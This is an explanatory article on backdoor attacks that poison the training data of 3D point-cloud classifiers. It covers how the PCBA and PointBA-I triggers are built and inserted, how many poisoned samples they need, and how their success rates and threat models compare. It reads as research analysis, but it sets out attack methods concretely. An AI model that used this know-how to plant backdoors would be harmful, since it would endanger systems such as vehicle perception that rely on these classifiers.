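# Inserted point-cluster triggers in 3D point-cloud classifiers

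## What are a point-cloud classifier and a backdoor?

A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a set of points in 3D space, usually measured on the surface of one object, and predicts the object's class, such as chair, lamp, car or pedestrian. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the network through its training data. The network works normally unless the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, in which case it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. For point clouds, the trigger can be a small cluster of extra points, like those a scanner would record from a ball.

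*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with an autonomous car. The car's scanner records a pedestrian as a set of points, which a classifier without a backdoor classifies correctly. If the pedestrian carries a ball, the ball adds a small group of points beside the body, and a backdoored classifier labels the whole set as a car. This scenario is hypothetical. In the paper's experiments, a program inserts the points, and the experiment closest to the scenario makes a classifier mistake scanned pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles.

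Their attack is known as PCBA. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack, PointBA-I, whose trigger is a small sphere near the object. Each paper presents its attack as the first backdoor on 3D point clouds.

### Point clouds and the datasets

A point cloud is an unordered set of points $\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, each with three coordinates. Some clouds also include other values for each point, such as colour, but attacks on classifiers mostly concern the coordinates alone. Unlike the pixels in a photograph, the points in a cloud are not arranged in rows and columns, and listing them in a different order does not change the object.

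Many clouds come from sensors, mainly LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Others come from computer-aided design (CAD) models, which describe a surface as a mesh of flat faces. A program scatters points over the faces in proportion to their area. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, drew 1,024 points from each model in this way and scaled every cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. Li and colleagues also use 1,024 points but scale the clouds into a cube with sides of length 1. This difference affects comparisons of trigger size, because a radius of 0.05 is a twentieth of the cube's width but only a fortieth of the sphere's diameter.

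Four datasets recur in the experiments.

- **ModelNet40** holds 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It belongs to ModelNet, the collection that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, built to train a network on 3D shapes.
- **ModelNet10** is a subset with 10 indoor classes. TIB's *ModelNet10, ModelNet40, and ScanObjectNN*, a library catalogue entry, counts 4,899 models, and Princeton University, which distributes the data, aligned their orientations by hand.
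- **ShapeNetPart** has 16 classes of shapes with labels for their parts. Li and colleagues use it for whole-shape classification, with 12,128 objects for training and 2,874 for testing.
- **KITTI** contains street scenes. Barrera, Beltrán and colleagues (2024), in *KITTI Object Detection Benchmark*, list 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, with LiDAR clouds alongside the camera images.

To turn KITTI into a classification task, Xiang and colleagues cut out the labelled objects along their bounding boxes, merged cars, vans and trucks into a "vehicle" class, and merged pedestrians and cyclists into a "human" class. They dropped every object with fewer than 256 points and randomly sampled 256 points from each of the rest, which left 2,662 clouds, half in each class. This task is much easier than the one a real car faces. Without any attack, all three of the networks they trained classify at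 least 99.5% of the test clouds correctly.

### How PointNet turns points into a class

Earlier networks mostly converted a cloud into a grid of small cubes or a set of rendered images. PointNet works on the points directly, so it has to give the same answer whatever order they arrive in. Its core is one formula:

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a single point and returns 1,024 numbers, called the point's features. PointNet applies $h$ with the same weights to every point, and in the basic version each point's features depend only on its own coordinates. For a cloud of $n$ points, this gives a table with $n$ rows and 1,024 columns, called feature channels.

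The next step is max pooling. In each channel $j$ the network keeps only the largest value over all points:

$$u_j = \max_{i=1,\dots,n} h_j(x_i)$$

Suppose there were only two channels, and three points had the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). Max pooling would return (0.7, 0.9), taking 0.7 from the second point and 0.9 from the first. The third point supplies neither value, so deleting it would not change the output. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima "critical points".

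A final network, $\gamma$, passes the 1,024 maxima through layers of 512 and 256 units and returns one score per class. The highest-scoring class is the prediction. The full PointNet also contains two auxiliary alignment networks, one for the input coordinates and one for intermediate features. Together they raise its accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.1% to 89.2%.

Other operations besides the maximum also ignore order. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025), a survey of networks that take sets as input, describes a general pattern in which a network encodes each element, combines the codes with a symmetric function, then processes the result. PointNet's symmetric function is the maximum, while an architecture called DeepSets uses the sum. Qi and colleagues chose the maximum because it did best in a direct comparison on ModelNet40. Max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy, average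 pooling 83.8% and an attention-weighted sum 83.0%. A plain network that read the points as one long list reached 45.0% when the points were sorted and 24.2% when they were not.

### What PointNet++ and DGCNN add

Because $h$ treats every point separately, PointNet does not directly capture local structure such as an edge or a corner. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by applying small PointNets to neighbourhoods. The network picks centre points spread widely over the cloud, gathers the points within a set radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet, including max pooling, on each group. This produces a smaller set of points with richer features, and the procedure repeats. In the basic classification version, the network summarises 512 neighbourhoods, then 128 larger ones, and a last level reduces the whole set to a single vector. The final maximum is therefore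 taken over summaries of regions instead of over single points, as it is in PointNet. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rises to 90.7% with the same 1,024 points.

DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), connects each point to its nearest neighbours, 20 in the standard setting. For each connection, it computes features from the point's position and the offset to its neighbour, then keeps the largest value in each channel across the point's connections. After each layer it rebuilds the graph, connecting each point to those with the most similar features, so two legs of a table can become neighbours even if they are far apart. Finally, the network pools over all points. The paper's description of the classifier has "a global max/sum pooling" here, but another passage mentions only a global maximum, so the final vector may also include a sum.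 DGCNN reaches 92.9% accuracy on ModelNet40.

Xiang and colleagues attack all three networks. Li and colleagues add a fourth, PointCNN. It adapts convolution, the basic operation of image networks, to points.

### Backdoors through poisoned data

Training a large network takes a great deal of data, and whoever trains it may collect that data from many donors. The attacker in PCBA is one of them. The attacker takes some clouds of one class, inserts the trigger, labels them as another class and contributes them. The trainer, who does not know this, ends up with the training set

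$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \cup \mathcal{B}$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ holds the poisoned samples, and trains the classifier in the ordinary way. To fit the false labels, the network has to learn that the trigger means the attacker's class. To fit the clean samples, it has to keep classifying everything else correctly. Ordinary training thus serves both of the attacker's aims at once, and the attacker never touches the training process.

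PCBA's attacker does not know the victim's architecture or see the trainer's clean data. The attacker does need their own data, which Xiang and colleagues assume follow the same distribution as the trainer's. This assumption holds in their ModelNet40 experiments because they randomly split the official training set, giving 1,000 clouds to the attacker and 8,843 to the trainer. An attacker who scanned their own objects with a different sensor would be at a disadvantage.

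A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, the better-known way to fool a classifier. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and adds, moves or deletes points in a test sample until the trained classifier gets it wrong. The attacker must compute these changes separately for each sample and usually needs the classifier's architecture and parameters. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger before training and can reuse it on objects that were not in any dataset.

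Adversarial examples for point clouds work poorly when the attacker has no access to the victim's model. Xiang and colleagues tested this with a surrogate classifier, a model that the attacker trains to stand in for the unknown one. They added 32 points to each test cloud, optimised the positions until the surrogate output the target class, and then tested the clouds on the victim classifiers. Across nine pairs of classes, the success rate ranged from 0 to 45.0% on PointNet++ and from 0 to 40.5% on DGCNN. They conclude that backdoors are the greater threat when the attacker cannot access the victim's model. That seems right within limits, but only the backdoor attacker needs to be able to alter the training set.

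### Kinds of attack and how to measure them

PCBA and PointBA-I are both poison-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the sample and its label. A person who checks the labels could notice a chair labeled "toilet". A clean-label attack avoids this by modifying only samples that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone, but the network can then learn the class from the object's shape and ignore the trigger. Li and colleagues' clean-label variant, PointCBA, therefore rotates each sample so that its features no longer resemble those of its class, and then adds the sphere. It succeeds only around half of the time.

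The attacks also differ in which objects the trigger is meant to affect. In PCBA, which is source-specific, the attacker poisons samples of one source class so that the trigger will make the classifier mislabel objects of that class, for example chairs as toilets. PointBA-I is an any-source attack. It poisons samples drawn at random from all classes except the target, and the trigger is meant to make the classifier assign objects of any class to the target class.

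The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger and the false label. In PCBA, Xiang and colleagues add 15 poisoned clouds to the trainer's 8,843 clean ones on ModelNet40, a rate of about 0.17%, and 30 to the 1,800 clean ones on KITTI, about 1.6%. Li and colleagues use a rate of 5% in their main experiments, or roughly 490 clouds on ModelNet40, and replace clean samples instead of adding to them. The two papers' rates apply to different tasks, because PCBA has to teach the network a rule about one class and PointBA-I a rule about all of them.

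Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the classifier assigns to the target class. For PCBA, these samples come only from the source class, so there may be few of them. On ModelNet40's cone-to-lamp pair, every published success rate is a multiple of 5%, as expected with a test set of 20 cones, where each cloud changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The rate also doesn't measure how the inserted ball affects the classification of objects from other classes.

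Li and colleagues define ASR over the whole data distribution. Read literally, their formula includes objects that already belong to the target class, which count as successes even if the trigger has no effect. Tables, the target class in their main ModelNet10 experiments, make up 9.8% of that dataset, so a classifier with no backdoor could score close to 10%. This makes little difference to success rates near 100%, but it would make a weak attack look more effective than it is.

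Clean accuracy (ACC) is the classifier's accuracy on test samples without the trigger. The attacker wants poisoning to leave it unchanged, because a trainer who checks the model on held-out data would notice a drop. On ModelNet40, Xiang and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of unpoisoned classifiers as 88.5% for PointNet, 91.5% for PointNet++ and 91.4% for DGCNN.

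## How is a cluster trigger built and put into the training data?

PCBA and PointBA-I differ in how they insert the trigger and in the attacker's position, but their poisoned clouds look much alike. Each contains an object with a small ball of points near it. *Information Blackhole* (2026), a paper on backdoors in point-cloud reconstruction networks, groups the two together as the attacks that insert local clusters.

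### Adding points: PCBA

The attacker in PCBA adds the trigger's points and leaves the object's own points alone. Xiang and colleagues write this as a union of two sets:

$$m(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{X}\cup\mathbf{V}, \qquad \mathbf{V}=\{\mathbf{u}_i+\mathbf{c} \mid i=1,\dots,n'\}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the original cloud of $n$ points, $\mathbf{V}$ is the cluster of $n'$ points, and $m(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{V})$ is the poisoned cloud. The vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ describe the cluster as if it sat at the origin, so they fix its shape and size, or its "local geometry". The attacker moves the whole cluster to the location $\mathbf{c}$. If $\mathbf{u}_1 = (0, 0, 0.04)$ and $\mathbf{c} = (0.5, 0, 0.2)$, the first trigger point lands at $(0.5, 0, 0.24)$.

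The attacker picks one $\mathbf{c}$ with the help of a surrogate classifier and uses it in every poisoned cloud and every test cloud. The $\mathbf{u}_i$ may change from cloud to cloud, because a scanner that records the same ball twice does not measure the same points on it. In one version of the attack, a random generator places each point on a sphere of radius $R$:

$$\mathbf{u} = (R\sin\theta\cos\varphi,\; R\sin\theta\sin\varphi,\; R\cos\theta)$$

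The attacker draws $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and $\pi$ and $\varphi$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, which crowds points towards the sphere's two poles instead of spreading them evenly. The attacker also adjusts $R$ to the spacing of the points in each cloud.

Xiang and colleagues chose to insert points rather than delete or shift the object's existing ones. Deletions and shifts depend on where those points are, which makes it hard to give all the poisoned samples a common pattern. An inserted cluster can be the same in every poisoned sample. It can mimic a carried ball or the stray points that vehicle exhaust causes in a street scan.

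The union raises the number of points from $n$ to $n + n'$. In most of the ModelNet40 experiments, the attacker adds 32 points to a cloud of 2,048, making 2,080. The trainer then keeps a random 1,024 of them, so on average about 16 trigger points reach the network. On KITTI, the attacker adds 32 points to 256, and the trainer keeps 128 of the 288, including about 14 from the trigger. The cluster makes up about 1.5% of a ModelNet40 cloud but 11% of a KITTI cloud.

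### Replacing points: PointBA-I

Li and colleagues treat a cloud as a matrix with one row per point, and their attacker overwrites some of the rows:

$$\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{X}) = (\mathbf{I}-\mathrm{Diag}(\boldsymbol{\delta}))\,\mathbf{X} + \mathrm{Diag}(\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{B}$$

$\mathbf{X}$ is now an $n \times 3$ matrix whose row $j$ holds the coordinates of point $\mathbf{x}_j$, and $\mathbf{B}$ is a matrix of the same size whose rows $\mathbf{b}_j$ are points on the trigger object. The vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has $n$ entries, each 0 or 1. $\mathrm{Diag}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ is the $n \times n$ matrix with those entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Row $j$ of the poisoned cloud is the original point $\mathbf{x}_j$ if $\delta_j = 0$ and the trigger point $\mathbf{b}_j$ if $\delta_j = 1$. For example, with four points and $\boldsymbol{\delta}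 = (0,1,0,0)$, the poisoned cloud is $\mathbf{x}_1, \mathbf{b}_2, \mathbf{x}_3, \mathbf{x}_4$.

The formula is a special case of a more general one in which a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ also transforms the object's remaining points. In PointBA-I, $\mathbf{A}$ is the identity, so it can be left out. Li and colleagues use a rotation for $\mathbf{A}$ in their other attacks.

Replacement keeps the number of points at $n$. The attacker chooses $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ at random with at most 5% of its entries equal to 1, which allows up to 51 replaced points in a cloud of 1,024. Li, Chen and colleagues report in the *Appendix of "PointBA"* that the trigger actually has about 30 points, so a poisoned cloud has about 994 points from the object and 30 from the sphere. In PCBA's ModelNet40 experiments, the attacker inserts almost the same number of trigger points, but roughly half as many reach the network.

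In the main experiments, the sphere has the same radius and centre in every poisoned cloud. Li and colleagues also define a variable version, $\mathbf{B}' = \alpha\mathbf{B} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$, in which a random factor $\alpha$ scales the sphere and a random vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ shifts it.

A real ball would block the scanner's laser from whatever is behind it and leave a gap in the object's scanned surface. PCBA removes no points, and PointBA-I removes them at random from the whole object, so neither quite reproduces a real scan.

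### How much does replacement change a cloud?

Li and colleagues wanted the poisoned clouds to stay close to the originals, so they derived an upper limit on the change. They measure it with a norm that adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows, $\|\mathbf{X}\| = \sum_j \|\mathbf{x}_j\|_2$. For PointBA-I, subtracting the original cloud from the poisoned one leaves

$$\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{X})-\mathbf{X} = \mathrm{Diag}(\boldsymbol{\delta})(\mathbf{B}-\mathbf{X})$$

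Every row with $\delta_j = 0$ is zero, so only the replaced points count. Suppose that no point lies further than a distance $r$ from the trigger point that would replace it. Then

$$\|\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{X})-\mathbf{X}\| = \sum_{j:\,\delta_j=1}\|\mathbf{b}_j-\mathbf{x}_j\|_2 \;\le\; r\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_1$$

where $\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_1$ is the number of ones in $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which is the number of replaced points. Note that $r$ is not the radius of the sphere.

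When 30 of a cloud's 1,024 points are replaced, the total change is at most $30r$. If every replaced point lies within 0.5 of its replacement, this limit is 15, or about 0.015 per point averaged over the whole cloud. Two points in a cube with sides of length 1 are at most $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart, so the total change in such a cube can never exceed about 52. An attacker can lower the limit by replacing fewer points or placing the object closer to the cloud.

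The bound is a weak measure of visibility. It pairs each trigger point with the point it replaces, but the pairing is arbitrary because the points have no order. Thirty trigger points packed into a ball and thirty scattered around the object can have the same bound and look very different. The norm also can't compare the two attacks, because a PCBA cloud has more rows than the original, so the subtraction is undefined.

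### How the poisoned samples get into the training set

PCBA's attackers first train the surrogate, a PointNet, on their own clouds (1,000 for ModelNet40, 200 for KITTI) for 250 epochs (passes through the data). They choose a source class $s$, a target class $t$ and the location $\mathbf{c}$, then insert the cluster into some of their clouds of class $s$, relabel these as $t$ and contribute them to the training data. The source and target can be quite different, and besides chair and toilet, Xiang and colleagues used pairs such as airplane and wardrobe, or laptop and chair. An attacker with 1,000 clouds across 40 classes has an average of 25 per class, so 15 poisoned samples typically use up more than half of the source-class clouds.

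To the trainer, who trains on the whole set as usual, the poisoned chairs are simply 15 more toilets.

PointBA-I needs no surrogate. In the algorithm in Li and colleagues' appendix, the attacker takes the finished training set of $N$ samples and randomly draws $\lfloor \epsilon N \rfloor$ of them, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen rate and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker removes these samples, overwrites some of their points with the sphere, changes their labels to $t$ and returns them to the set. The user then trains a network on the altered set in the standard way. As written, the algorithm draws from all the data, whereas the main paper excludes the target class.

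### What each attacker must know and control

PCBA's attacker does not know the victim's architecture, loss function or training settings, and does not have the other donors' clean data. Xiang and colleagues kept to these limits in their experiments by always using a PointNet surrogate trained only on the attacker's clouds, even when the victim was a PointNet++ or a DGCNN.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker with more access to the data, who can read the training set and rewrite part of it, as the publisher of a public dataset could. But this attacker needs much less computation, because the sphere's position and size are fixed in advance and no step of the method depends on a network.

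Later papers place PointBA-I in different threat models. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) builds on its sphere and assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can typically poison less than 10% of the data. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares PointBA-I with a new attack, assuming that the attacker has full access to the architecture and controls the training. The new attack needs this access and control because it optimises the trigger and the victim model together, but PointBA-I does not use them.

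### How much poison each attack uses

The table compares the amounts of poison, in total and per source class. For PointBA-I, the attacker replaces 492 of the 9,843 training clouds.

| | PCBA, ModelNet40 | PCBA, KITTI | PointBA-I, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training clouds | 8,843 | 1,800 | 9,351 |
| Poisoned clouds | 15 | 30 | 492 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.17% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Possible source classes | 1 | 1 | 39 |
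| Poisoned clouds per source class | 15 | 30 | about 13 on average |

PointBA-I uses 33 times as many poisoned samples in total on ModelNet40 as PCBA does, but the amounts per source class are nearly equal because PointBA-I's 492 samples are spread over 39 classes. The gap in poisoning rates therefore isn't good evidence that PCBA's trigger is easier to learn. Experimenters also choose the rate. Feng and colleagues rebuilt PointBA-I with a sphere of 3% of the points, close to the original 30 points, but poisoned 10% of the training set.

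PointBA-I has about twice as many poisoned samples as an average ModelNet40 class has training clouds (about 246). Its target class in ModelNet40, "toilet", is larger than most. Judging by the class shares that Li and colleagues give for the ModelNet10 subset, it has somewhat over 400 clouds in the training and test sets combined. After poisoning, most of the training clouds labeled "toilet" are therefore not toilets, and anyone who looked through that class would notice. PCBA's 15 chairs among a few hundred real toilets would be much easier to miss.

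Li and colleagues tested an automatic version of such an inspection on ModelNet10. They trained a small network on hand-designed shape descriptors from a clean fifth of the data, then used it to discard clouds whose labels did not seem to fit. This filter removed up to 82% of the poisoned clouds, along with up to 24% of the whole dataset. It caught only 14% of the poisoned clouds from the clean-label PointCBA attack.

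### One source class or any class

Shan and colleagues call source-specific attacks "domain-restricted" and any-source attacks, including PointBA-I, "universal". For an any-source backdoor, the network $f$ has to satisfy

$$f(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{X})) = t \quad \text{for } \mathbf{X} \text{ from every class.}$$

The object's shape is then irrelevant whenever the sphere is present, and the network can learn to predict the target class from the sphere alone. Using poisoned samples from many classes encourages this, because the sphere is the only feature they share.

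A source-specific backdoor, taken strictly, involves two conditions:

$$f(m(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{V})) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } \mathbf{X} \text{ belongs to class } s\\ y & \text{if } \mathbf{X} \text{ belongs to another class } y\end{cases}$$

Now the network has to recognise the cluster and the object together, so that it labels a chair with the ball "toilet" but still labels a lamp with the ball "lamp". *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) includes the second condition in its definition of a perfectly successful attack. The original PCBA objective has only the first condition, plus accuracy on clean clouds. Its training data contain no correctly labelled lamp with a ball, so a network that learned "ball means toilet" would fit them as well as one that learned the narrower rule.

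Experiments on images suggest that a network often learns the broader rule, assigning triggered images to the target whatever their class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, pasted a box onto 200 traffic-sign images from a single class and gave them a false label, which poisoned 0.5% of the training set. The network then assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target, but also 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. With 2,000 images from the same class, the overall figure rose to only 67.1%, but with 2,000 images from ten classes it rose to 95.8%, so the variety of source classes mattered more than the number of poisoned images.

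Tang and colleagues made a much more selective backdoor by adding "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. With 2% attack images and 0.1% cover images, 97% of triggered images from the source class were classified as the target class, compared with 12.1% of those from other classes. PCBA uses no cover samples. *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, defines "source-specific" by which class the attacker draws the samples from, and PCBA fits that definition. However, PCBA's success rates cover only the source class, so they can't show whether the rule the network learns is equally specific.

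One hint from point clouds comes from a backdoor detection test by Xiang and colleagues, which searches each class for a nearby location where a single inserted point makes the classifier mislabel most of the class's clouds. In the network poisoned to label night stands as tables, two classes gave unusually strong signals pointing to "table", a kind of spillover they call "collateral damage". The test is indirect because it inserts one point instead of the real cluster, and some pairs of similar classes give such signals without any attack.

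The KITTI task has only two classes, so the source class is the only class other than the target. A source-specific attack on KITTI is therefore also an any-source attack.

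## How often does the attack succeed, and how few poisoned samples does it need?

PCBA had success rates from 87% to 100% across its main experiments. PointBA-I, which uses far more poisoned clouds, reached 97% to 100%.

### PCBA on nine pairs of classes

Xiang and colleagues picked seven pairs of source and target class on ModelNet40, arbitrarily by their own account, and used both possible pairs on KITTI. For each pair they chose one location and built four attacks there, which differ only in how the trigger points are arranged:

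- evenly spaced on a sphere of radius 0.04
- at random on a sphere
- at random inside a ball
- at random on half a sphere, like the side of a ball that faces a scanner

This gave them 36 poisoned training sets. They trained a PointNet, a PointNet++ and a DGCNN on each, then inserted clusters of the same kind at the same location into the test clouds of the source class. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in percent, among the four arrangements.

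| Source → target | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair → toilet | 93.0–94.0 | 95.0–97.0 | 87.0–96.0 |
| vase → curtain | 93.0–98.0 | 88.0–98.0 | 92.0–98.0 |
| laptop → chair | 95.0–100 | 94.0–100 | 92.0–100 |
| night stand → table | 91.9–96.5 | 89.5–96.5 | 93.0–97.7 |
| sofa → monitor | 90.0–95.0 | 91.0–98.0 | 87.0–97.0 |
| cone → lamp | 90.0–100 | 90.0–100 | 90.0–95.0 |
| airplane → wardrobe | 94.0–98.0 | 96.0–99.0 | 96.0–97.0 |
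| human → vehicle (KITTI) | 91.2–99.4 | 87.6–99.1 | 94.9–99.7 |
| vehicle → human (KITTI) | 87.3–91.2 | 87.6–92.7 | 90.6–95.5 |

The attack succeeded about as often on the human-to-vehicle pair, the closest to the pedestrian with the ball, as on the ModelNet40 pairs. The vehicle-to-human pair had the lowest average success rate, about 91%. None of these tests used a filter that removes suspicious points.

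Some of the figures rest on very few test clouds. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), which supplied the adversarial attack used for comparison below, describes ModelNet40 as "very imbalanced" and lists its ten largest classes. Three of PCBA's seven source classes on ModelNet40 (laptop, night stand and cone) are not among them. With 20 test cones, a rate of 90% means 18 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The range for cones is only one cone narrower on DGCNN than on the other two networks.

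Ten of the twelve laptop rates are also multiples of 5%, which suggests that the laptop class has about 20 test clouds. The other two rates are 94.0% and 92.0%, so the number of clouds counted may have varied between experiments.

Results for the larger classes are more reliable. The rates for chairs, vases, sofas and airplanes are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 test clouds per class, and each KITTI class has 331. But the table gives only one value for each combination of attack and network, so it doesn't show how much retraining the same network would change the rate.

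### PointBA-I on four networks

Li and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs. They poisoned 5% of the training set and chose the target classes at random: "table" on ModelNet10, "toilet" on ModelNet40 and "lamp" on ShapeNetPart. The table below gives the success rate in percent and, in brackets, the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, relative to the clean networks reported in the paper's appendix.

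| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5 (−0.35) | 99.3 (+0.31) | 100 (+0.28) |
| PointNet++ | 97.5 (−0.17) | 98.6 (−0.32) | 99.1 (−0.10) |
| DGCNN | 100 (−0.42) | 100 (−0.02) | 99.5 (−0.45) |
| PointCNN | 97.8 (−0.68) | 97.0 (−0.32) | 97.5 (−1.16) |

The choice of target class made little difference to the attack's success rate, which stayed between 95.8% and 98.5% when Li and colleagues repeated the attack on PointNet++ with each of the ten ModelNet10 classes as the target. The smallest class, bathtubs (2.7% of the dataset), and the largest, chairs (22.2%), gave the two lowest rates, so there is no clear trend with class size. The success rate of the clean-label attack, PointCBA, varied much more across the same ten classes, from 23.1% to 64.5%.

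Training often includes random changes to the point clouds to make the network more robust, and these could in principle blur the trigger. Li and colleagues tested three such changes on PointNet++ with ModelNet10, where the attack succeeds 97.5% of the time without them. Small random shifts of the points lowered the success rate to 97.3%, random scaling to 96.4%, and rotations of up to 30° to 91.1%.

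### The cost in clean accuracy

Across the 28 PCBA attacks on ModelNet40, the clean accuracy of the poisoned networks was close to that of unpoisoned ones:

| Network | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.5% | 87.8–89.2% |
| PointNet++ | 91.5% | 90.2–91.9% |
| DGCNN | 91.4% | 90.6–91.7% |

On KITTI, clean accuracy never fell below 99.1%.

These ranges come from the full results in the supplement. The summary table in the main paper lists a different average clean accuracy for DGCNN with evenly spaced clusters on ModelNet40, 92.9%, which would mean that poisoning raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points. This is probably an error, because the seven individual values range from 90.8% to 91.7% and average 91.3%.

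Accuracy also fluctuates without any attack. In *Survey and Evaluation of Neural 3D Shape Classification Approaches*, Mirbauer, Krabec and colleagues measured test accuracy on ModelNet40 at the best epoch of a training run and at the three epochs on either side. On the point clouds supplied by the networks' developers, PointNet's accuracy ranged from 87.0% to 87.8% and PointNet++'s from 89.1% to 90.0%. Most of the changes under PCBA and PointBA-I are no larger than these ranges. PCBA's largest drop, 1.3 points on PointNet++, is somewhat outside them, but it is the worst result from 28 attacks.

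PointBA-I most clearly reduces accuracy for PointCNN on ShapeNetPart, where accuracy falls from 98.26% to 97.1% and the error rate rises from 1.7% to 2.9%. On average over the twelve combinations, PointBA-I lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

A trainer who checked only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect either attack, but overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If a network misclassified all 20 test cones, its accuracy on the 2,468 ModelNet40 test clouds would fall by only 0.8 points. Xiang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as preserving accuracy in every class, but the results they report combine all classes.

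### How few poisoned samples are enough?

Xiang and colleagues tested PCBA with different numbers of poisoned clouds on three class pairs: chair to toilet, vase to curtain, and laptop to chair. They used the cluster whose points are placed at random inside a ball. With eight poisoned clouds added to the 8,843 clean ones, all three attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Eight clouds are 0.09% of the training set, and an attacker who owned 1,000 clouds would have about three times that many from an average class.

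Part of the reason so few are enough is probably the way training weighs mistakes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each sample adds

$$-\log p$$

to the total that training tries to minimise, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the sample's label. Suppose the network gives a poisoned chair a probability of 0.001 of being a toilet. That chair adds about 6.9 to the loss, while a clean cloud with $p = 0.99$ adds only 0.01. Eight such chairs add as much as roughly 5,500 clean clouds that the network already fits well, so training has a strong incentive to fit them. Learning the cluster is a cheap way to do so, because none of the clean clouds contains it and so none of them contradicts the new rule.

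The success rates above 80% on test clouds show that the network learned something more general than the eight individual chairs. Memorising those chairs would have fit the training data equally well, but it would not have made the network misclassify new chairs with the cluster.

Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for PointBA-I on PointNet++ with ModelNet10, up to about 10%, and the success rate stayed above 90% throughout. *Justlookup* (2019), a paper on point-cloud feature extraction, uses a ModelNet10 split with 3,991 training clouds. On that split, the default poisoning rate of 5% amounts to 199 clouds, or about 22 from each of the nine possible source classes, more than twice the eight that PCBA needed from its single source class. Because the success rate never fell below 90%, the experiment doesn't show how few samples PointBA-I needs.

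The number of poisoned samples matters more when the attacker can't change labels. In the same experiment, PointCBA's success rate rose with the poisoning rate but reached only 54%, at a poisoning rate of 7%.

Neither experiment shows how many poisoned samples an attack on scanned objects needs. Xiang and colleagues used 30 poisoned clouds for KITTI and reported no results for smaller numbers.

### Why a backdoor works on an unknown network when adversarial examples do not

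The 32-point adversarial examples that Xiang and colleagues made on their surrogate transferred poorly to victim networks trained on clean data. The table compares their success rates across the nine pairs with the results of the 36 backdoor attacks.

| Victim | Adversarial examples: range | Average | Backdoor: range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 10.5–45.5% | 28.4% | 87.3–100% | 94.7% |
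| PointNet++ | 0–45.0% | 9.1% | 87.6–100% | 94.9% |
| DGCNN | 0–40.5% | 17.7% | 87.0–100% | 94.4% |

Adversarial examples succeeded most often against PointNet, which has the same architecture as the surrogate, but they still failed more than half the time on every pair. Against PointNet++, they never succeeded on four of the nine pairs.

The adversarial success rates may even be too high. Xiang and colleagues report 45.5%, 18.2% and 27.3% for the cone-to-lamp pair, which match 5/11, 2/11 and 3/11. Rates calculated over all 20 test cones would be multiples of 5%, so these must leave out some of the test clouds. They may cover only the clouds for which the attack had already fooled the surrogate.

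Xiang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to max pooling. An added point can affect a PointNet only if it becomes a critical point, meaning that it supplies the maximum value of at least one feature. The attacker finds positions where this happens in the surrogate, but the victim has learned different features, so the same points may not be critical there. The problem arises even when the two networks have the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights. Xiang and colleagues also cite an attack designed to transfer better, which succeeded less than 65% of the time even though the attacker used the victim's training set.

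A backdoor avoids this problem because the victim is trained on the trigger. Each victim learns its own response to the cluster by fitting the false labels with whatever features it has, so it doesn't matter whether the cluster would have affected an unpoisoned victim or which features the surrogate uses. PCBA takes only the cluster's location from the surrogate. This explains why the average success rate is almost the same on all three victims, even though only one shares the surrogate's architecture.

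The comparison is also a rough control for whether 32 extra points would make any network misclassify, poisoned or not. If that were the main cause, points optimised separately for each cloud should have worked at least as well as a cluster in a fixed location, but they worked far less often. A direct test would be to insert the PCBA clusters into test clouds and classify them with unpoisoned networks.

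### What the KITTI test leaves out

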